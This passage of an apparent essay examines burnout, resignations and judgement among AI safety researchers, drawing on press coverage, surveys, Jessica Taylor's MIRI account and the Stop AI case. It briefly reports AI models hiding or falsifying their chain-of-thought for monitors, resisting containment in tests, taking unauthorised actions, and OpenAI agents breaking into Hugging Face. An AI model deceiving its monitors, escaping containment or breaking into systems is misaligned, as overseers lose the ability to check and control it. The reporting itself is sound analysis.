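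Staff have also put pressure on the companies without resigning. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a rebellion led by elite researchers within the industry. By September, the July letter on pacing AI development had more than 1,300 signatures. Nolan reports that, partly in response to such concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

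Neither side of this debate says much about health. Coxon came closest when he urged researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like." Quitting may relieve someone who feels guilty about building dangerous AI, but someone who is mainly lonely may feel worse after losing the only colleagues who understood their fear.

### Fear about unreleased models

The most detailed press report on staff fears is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these safely. They also said that the strongest models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

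One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for whoever was checking. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit before safety.

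An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

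Both replies and most of what the sources said were about the models. The sources were making a professional judgement, which people can do calmly, as when an aircraft engineer refuses to certify a plane. The report is good evidence that some people inside both companies have serious doubts about the models, but it gives no number for the "many" employees, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. It doesn't show how many staff were anxious, burnt out or ready to quit.

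Some retellings made the staff sound more emotional. Raw Story published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) about five hours later, and the celebrity news site TMZ ran *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) the same day. Someone who compulsively checks AI news could have seen the story three times by evening and felt that the evidence was growing, even though all three articles relied on the same interviews.

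### What the press reports

A resignation in protest suits a news story because it has a date, a named person, a famous employer and usually a quotable statement. Burnout is harder to report because it develops over months, and people may not recognise it until long afterwards. They also have good reason not to tell a journalist, since their next employer can read the article. Those who lose hope may keep quiet to avoid discouraging former colleagues.

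Differences in who speaks out can badly distort readers' impressions of why people leave. Suppose 100 people leave AI safety jobs in a year: 10 in protest, 15 because they have lost hope, 25 from exhaustion and 50 for a better job. The news covers half of the protesters but only one in 50 of the others. Readers will hear about five protesters and perhaps two other people, and may conclude that about 70% of those who leave do so in protest, when the true share is 10%.

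Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, but researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, lists nine others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread so much further than earlier ones.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, argues that news of the resignation spread when earlier warnings hadn't because many outsiders had become convinced that AI mattered. By September, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a run of mathematical breakthroughs had persuaded them. He adds that the story then spread because "fear sells" and people can't look away from it.

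Publicity helped too. According to Lambert, Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread the post, and considers this normal practice. He doesn't think there was a conspiracy, because nobody involved expected so much attention, and he defends Coxon's sincerity against personal attacks.

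Lambert is more critical of the companies' culture. He thinks many of their employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy", and that living among people who think alike distorts their forecasts. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. He bases his account on his own conversations and those of friends outside the two companies. Some of what he describes may simply be how people behave when they believe they have a few years to prevent a disaster. But he could be right that people who share a fear make each other more afraid when they work together.

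Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, was less surprised by Coxon than by the colleagues who agreed with him. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Critics of alarm also have to compete for readers, and Newport's title is at least as frightening as anything Coxon wrote, although Anthropic had made no such threat.

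ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced Coxon as a former safety researcher, when his job was to help build the models. This small error makes his exit sound like evidence that the people responsible for safety are giving up.

### The people who stay

Most people who enter AI safety seem to stay. MATS has reported that about 80% of its alumni still work in the field, and the LinkedIn analysis of nine fellowships found a similar share. MATS has an interest in reporting a high figure, and the result depends on which jobs count as AI safety. Someone who trains models at Anthropic, for example, might count in one analysis but not in another.

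The annual loss implied by this figure also depends on how long ago people finished. If the typical alumnus finished two years earlier, 80% retention implies that about 11% leave each year, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. If the typical gap is one year, the annual loss is 20%. At 11% a year, a field of 1,100 people would lose about 120 annually. The public cases are a tiny fraction of that, and several wouldn't count as losses, since at least seven of the ten people in the table continued to work on AI safety in some form.

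By comparison, 45% of the respondents to Greenberg's survey had at least considered cutting back or leaving. The surveys cover different people, but both figures could be accurate. Many people think about quitting during a bad month and then recover, and others want to quit but can't. A researcher may need the job for a visa, have no savings after several short fellowships, or feel that leaving would mean abandoning everyone alive.

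Two organisations with the same turnover can have very different levels of distress. For example, in one organisation a fifth of the staff might be distressed, and each year 30% of them leave, along with 5% of the rest. In another, three-fifths might be distressed, but only 12% of them leave because jobs elsewhere are scarce, along with 7% of the rest. Total turnover is 10% in both.

A change in the number of resignations is just as hard to interpret. Resignations may rise because people are more frightened, or because their shares have vested, METR is hiring, or a famous colleague has left. They may fall because conditions have improved or because nobody else is hiring. A company could also reduce resignations without making its staff any less tired, by paying a bonus to everyone who stays another year.

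## What the record shows about reliability

If many people in AI safety are frightened or exhausted, outsiders may wonder how far to trust their work and warnings. That depends on at least four qualities, and a person can be strong in one and weak in another. Sustained output means doing useful work year after year. Sound judgement means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting on them sensibly. Psychological stability means staying well enough to function and to distinguish fears from facts. Independence from the group means being able to disagree with colleagues and notice when they are wrong.

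An engineer could publish a good paper every year while copying all her forecasts from her housemates. A forecaster with an excellent record could be too depressed to work for months at a time.

### Sustained output

Most people in the field seem to keep working. About half of Greenberg's respondents said the strain made them at least moderately less effective, but very few appeared to have a clinical disorder. The survey is good evidence that people can function under strain, but it probably missed those who had stopped working, so it is weaker evidence that nearly everyone does.

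People can also do good work shortly before a breakdown, so the quality of their work may give no warning. Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes her time as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and her psychotic episode in October 2017. She counts some of her work at MIRI among the best she has done, including a contribution to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Nate Soares of MIRI also called her contributions valuable.

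Poor output is just as hard to interpret. When MIRI said in 2020 that its main research had largely failed, the most likely reason was that the problem was very hard, and healthy people fail at hard problems too. Taylor later argued that MIRI had published much less good work since 2017, though she acknowledged that disillusionment might have biased her view. MIRI had also started to keep much of its research secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was doing less or publishing less. People can also misread their own output, as makataomu did by treating signs of poor mental health as failures of discipline.

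### Sound judgement

A high p(doom) doesn't show that someone has lost their judgement. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. According to Nolan, Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

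Hubinger also judged the risk from existing models to be "low", as both Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* and ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reported. He worried about later systems that might improve themselves. A low risk now is compatible with a total risk of over 10%. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% this year and rose by half every year, the total over ten years would be about 11%.

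Someone whose fear had spread to everything connected with AI would probably not have made that distinction. Hubinger had also looked closely at the question a year earlier, as one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the Anthropic models then in use would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. A reviewer needn't agree with every conclusion, but Hubinger's "low" is close to this one.

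Hubinger works for Anthropic, which sells the models, and this may give him a reason to call them safe. But he also announced that the company had no plan for superintelligence, which an employee who was mainly protecting it would be unlikely to do.

None of this shows that Hubinger's 10% estimate is right. People can check his judgement about current models against tests and incidents, but not a forecast of extinction. Nolan compares the estimate with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about humans losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years and the survey set no such limit, so his is more alarming than the matching figures suggest.

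Changing one's mind is another possible sign of good judgement. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce that risk.

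Christiano may have been responding to new evidence, since there was plenty that summer. But he spoke within days of Coxon's resignation, when many of his peers were warning of danger, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the evidence and his peers each influenced him. This would be easier to judge if researchers wrote down in advance which events would change their minds, and by how much.

A person can also fear something they think is unlikely. Taylor had what she calls paranoid fantasies that a MIRI executive would have her killed, but she writes that, if asked to bet, she would have bet strongly against it.

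### Psychological stability

Taylor published her account after a former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation that aimed to save the world, described being harmed there. Taylor thought much the same had happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on clear thinking.

She says MIRI became very secretive in 2017, when its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when such AI would arrive, saying that discussing it would bring the danger closer. She increasingly felt that solving alignment was her job in particular, and that even her small actions might do enormous harm.

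That autumn she took psychedelics as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. During the psychotic episode that followed, she believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months.

Taylor counts at least three other people in the immediate circle of MIRI and CFAR who went into psychiatric hospital, but notes that most people there had no such episode. Others dispute the number of cases. A pseudonymous commenter wrote that at least four people who had worked with the two organisations had psychotic episodes, and someone who knew the staff well replied that they had no idea who the commenter meant.

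Even an agreed count would mean little without the size of the circle, which nobody seems to have worked out. Suppose one in 1,000 young adults typically enters a psychiatric hospital each year. Over three years, a circle of 300 people would have about one case and a circle of 1,500 would have four or five, so four cases would be alarming only in the smaller circle.

People disagree even more about the causes. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, replied beneath Taylor's post that most of the cases involved a group around Michael Vassar, who once ran MIRI. Alexander claimed that this group taught people to distrust MIRI, CFAR and society in general, encouraged them to take psychedelics, and discouraged psychiatric treatment. He acknowledged that he had no hard evidence for all of this. After speaking to Vassar, he added that Vassar disagreed with his assessment, but that they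 agreed one part of the community had a cluster of related cases around 2017.

In *Occupational Infohazards*, published that December, Taylor rejected most of Alexander's explanation. She had used psychedelics and felt that people around her were behaving harmfully before she talked much with Vassar. When she became ill, friends looked after her for a week and then, in contact with Vassar, sent her to hospital. She thought he was only a small part of what had influenced her. Two other people who had been psychotic and had talked with him a lot also said he wasn't the main cause.

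She gives more weight to her job in her own explanation. MIRI's researchers were supposed to think seriously about unlikely but terrible outcomes, including an AI that tortured vast numbers of people. In her psychosis she imagined that she had created hell, which she describes as a natural extension of that thinking. But most of the other people at MIRI who thought about the same outcomes stayed well.

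Soares wrote that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he recognised some of the conversations and felt that she had misunderstood him. She wrote that he had often talked about the need for a plan to save the world, and described one in which a small group would take over. He replied that the plan was only his best concrete idea, that he had never had much confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. Taylor answered that she hadn't meant to imply that MIRI would be in charge. Two people who both seem honest remembered the plan so differently that their memories are a poor basis for deciding what made one of them ill.

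Taylor says she isn't sad that she went to MIRI instead of Google or a university, and she thinks that ordinary companies often harm their employees too.

### Independence from the group

At a conference in early 2017, Taylor heard another attendee joke about a "short timelines bug" that was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. Taylor disagreed, and says that colleagues tried hard to change her mind. One person in the community told her that her view implied she thought she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly object to that argument.

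Five to 15 years from early 2017 is 2022 to 2032. That range looked reasonable by late 2026, because the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and leading figures in the field gave a median of 2033 for AI that could do most jobs. A belief can therefore spread through social pressure and still turn out to be right. But social pressure isn't evidence, and a group that uses it will have trouble noticing when its beliefs are wrong.

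This matters to anyone who treats agreement among experts as a reason for confidence. If *n* people make equally good forecasts and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With 59 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Even at 0.1 it is only about nine.

The estimates that 59 leading figures gave in February 2026 ranged from 5% to 95%, but one critic still called the exercise an echo chamber. The critic argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a broad outlook, and had given them essays by central members of the same circle before asking for their opinions. An organiser granted that recent information had influenced some guests, but thought that many had probably answered before reading the essays and that many had already considered the questions.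 Both could be right, because people who have read each other's work for ten years can make the same mistake without reading the essays.

Samuel Marks has remarked that Anthropic's more senior employees are more concerned about extinction. His remark is ambiguous for the same reason, because senior staff see more of the evidence but have also spent longer among colleagues who share the fear.

Taylor describes another kind of pressure at CFAR and MIRI, where people tried to improve themselves by "debugging" one another, which meant finding and fixing the psychological causes of their problems. She says that people with more status debugged those with less, and that at CFAR these conversations sometimes overlapped with arguments about who should stay in the organisation. Disagreement is risky in such a place because a superior can treat an objection as a psychological problem to fix.

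In 2016 or 2017 she asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and the instructor said yes. CFAR's head at the time later clarified that people usually accepted those who didn't want to change. In 2026 Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours listeners about a milder version of this hope: part of her believes that she can "just not be a human". She suspects she got the idea from a community that values self-improvement so much.

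Accounts of CFAR conflict. A pseudonymous commenter wrote that its staff became alienated from the rest of society. Someone who had worked there replied that this matched "zero percent" of their experience and that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger. Another former insider said that several of the commenter's claims were flatly false, and that many had a grain of truth but distorted what happened.

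The votes on Taylor's post are a small piece of evidence about independence. The post had more than 200 points on LessWrong before Alexander replied. By December it had fallen to 61, while his reply had 382. The change could mean that readers thought he had supplied important facts she left out, or that they trusted a famous member over a critic.

Allegations of abuse raise a more serious question about what a group will overlook. *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023), a Bloomberg Businessweek feature, investigated alleged sexual misconduct in the same Bay Area circles. When one woman asked around about stories she had heard about male leaders, her peers dismissed them as minor flaws that didn't matter compared with the threat from AI. She later accused an AI researcher she had dated of sexual misconduct and went to the San Francisco police.

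These are allegations, and a magazine feature can't show how common such behaviour was. But the excuse she describes is a predictable danger for people who think they are saving the world, since almost any complaint looks small next to extinction. The excuse is bad even for someone who cares only about extinction. If a researcher's behaviour drives away two equally good researchers, protecting him is a net loss of one researcher to the field.

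### The crisis at Stop AI

Stop AI is a small protest group that has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. On the morning of 21 November 2025, its co-founder Sam Kirchner was due to speak at a press conference with other defendants before their trial. Shortly before 4 a.m. he posted that he was no longer part of the group. He then went missing, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after receiving information about him.

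Fortune (2026) reported that Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI said that it had removed him in 2025 and had always been nonviolent, and that its current leaders were deeply committed to keeping it that way.

A fellow organiser said that Kirchner "had the weight of the world on his shoulders". Kirchner seems to have given no public account of his state of mind or intentions, so it would be wrong to present him as an example of a breakdown.

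Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* treats the case as a warning about people's language. The press release for the November event quoted Kirchner as saying that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of the people he loved and everyone else on earth. Most people think force is justified to prevent a murder, so a reader who took the comparison literally could conclude that it was justified here too.

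That is a reason to choose words carefully, but one case can't show how often such language leads to violence. Thousands of people think AI could kill everyone, and nearly all of them respond by doing research, writing to politicians or protesting outside offices. Suppose the language doubled the chance that one of them would turn violent, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Among 5,000 such people, the expected number who turn violent would rise from 0.5 to 1, and nobody could detect that increase from a single incident.

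The case also suggests that independence is not always good. If the reports are accurate, Kirchner broke with the group's opinion, and the group was right to hold to it. The pressure to conform that can stop people from questioning a forecast can also stop them from hurting others.

### Is staying sane a decision?

Yudkowsky claims that he stays sane partly by deciding to. When a reader asked what he meant by sanity, he said he was talking about people who stop meeting even their own low standards. He thinks that many people behave strangely in a crisis because they expect to, and that they can change that expectation.

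Some of his readers' experience supports this. One tried his trick for getting out of bed and couldn't do it, but stopped having trouble getting up anyway. Perhaps expecting to get up was enough. Another reader suggested that people now learn from social media that bad news ought to traumatise them, and then behave as if it has.

Yet most people may not need to decide to stay sane. One commenter argued that staying sane is the normal human reaction to danger, even when people expect the world to end soon. Earlier generations lived through famines, plagues and wars, and most people carried on. If 95 in 100 people would stay sane without trying, then the decision will seem to work for 95 in 100 of those who make it, even if it has no effect.

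His claim is also hard to test because he makes an exception for people with a problem in their brain chemistry, and that exception could cover anyone who decides to stay sane and fails. The exception is humane, and some cases probably are medical. Testing the claim would require deciding before the crisis whom the exception covers and then seeing who coped.

Taylor's account suggests why the exception may need to be large. She went days without sleep and became more and more paranoid. Someone in that state can make decisions, but the illness affects their judgement. During her psychosis she was afraid to move in case she harmed the people around her, which would have been considerate if her beliefs had been true.

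Another commenter objected that sanity requires more than avoiding drama. People also have to keep learning about their situation and acting sensibly, and they can fail at this quietly. The commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky's contempt for journalists who ask how he copes might be such a failure, if some of them were offering him a real chance to influence the public. Someone who followed his minimum plan of staying still and dying quietly would be stable but get nothing done.

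Yudkowsky is probably right that people have some control over how they behave when afraid, such as whether they quit a job overnight or shout at a colleague. There is little evidence that a decision can prevent depression or psychosis, and he doesn't claim that it can.

### Why the record can't settle the matter

Nobody seems to have measured anyone's judgement both before and after they became distressed, though it wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could make a few forecasts every week about things that will be settled within months, such as whether a company will release a model by June. If events to which she gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time in an ordinary year but only 70% of the time while she is burnt out, her judgement has got worse. About 25 such forecasts made while burnt out would give her roughly an 80% chance of noticing a change that large. Without a record like this,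 people have to rely on her opinion of her judgement, which may be just as unreliable.

There is no control group either. Taylor thinks that San Francisco's startups regularly produce cult-like groups and the same psychological symptoms. If so, MIRI in 2017 should be compared with a startup in the same city whose staff were as young, ambitious and interested in psychedelics, but whose work was unrelated to AI risk, such as a food delivery app. If they became ill just as often, fear of the end of the world would explain little of the illness at MIRI.

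The people who write these accounts are also unusual. Taylor waited four years, largely out of fear, and spoke up only after another account had been well received. Others stay silent because they are still afraid, have signed agreements, or don't want to hurt former friends. Some who were very ill can't face writing about it, and some have died. Researchers who have been calm and productive for ten years have little reason to publish an account.

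Taylor's account is the most detailed, but nearly all the possible causes she and others mention were present at once, and most are hard to separate from one another.

| Possible cause | Why it is hard to isolate |
|---|---|
| Psychedelics | She took them to treat problems she already had, and those problems could have led to the illness anyway |
| Lack of sleep | It can trigger psychosis, but it can also be an early sign of it |
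| Secrecy at work | It also left her with fewer people who could tell her that a fear was unrealistic |
| Thinking about terrible outcomes | This was part of the job, so it came with MIRI's other pressures |
| Vassar's circle | People who were already unhappy with MIRI had more reason to listen to him |
| Earlier mental health problems | They may have made all the other causes more harmful |

Six causes, each present or absent, make 64 combinations. The public record has perhaps five cases from this circle, several known only from other people's accounts, and no details about people who had the same combinations of causes but stayed well. More memoirs would help a little, especially from people who stayed well.

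It is just as hard to tell whether distress distorts what people believe about AI. Finding out whether low mood makes people think catastrophe is more likely would require experiments rather than memoirs.

### Long reflection as a standard for AI

Human steadiness also matters to some proposals for alignment. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people value, so some researchers have suggested that an AI should aim for whatever a person, or humanity, would want after learning much more and thinking for a very long time. Their proposal assumes that long thought makes people wiser, which Dai questions in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, or on inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to think human values are immune to similar failures, so even an AI trying to help could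 corrupt them by accident.

Researchers who spend years thinking about extinction are in a partly similar position. They reason about enormous stakes, far from ordinary experience and often among people who agree with them, and Taylor's account suggests that this can go badly. But the person in these proposals need not worry about rent, lose sleep or take drugs, and nobody would be racing to finish first. Designers could also restart the reflection or compare several people's conclusions, which no researcher can do with their own life. However, the reflection might last far longer than a career. If there were a 1% chance each year of becoming stuck in a mistaken belief, the chance of being stuck within a century would be 63%. Comparing several people would catch such mistakes only if they didn't all tend to make the same ones.
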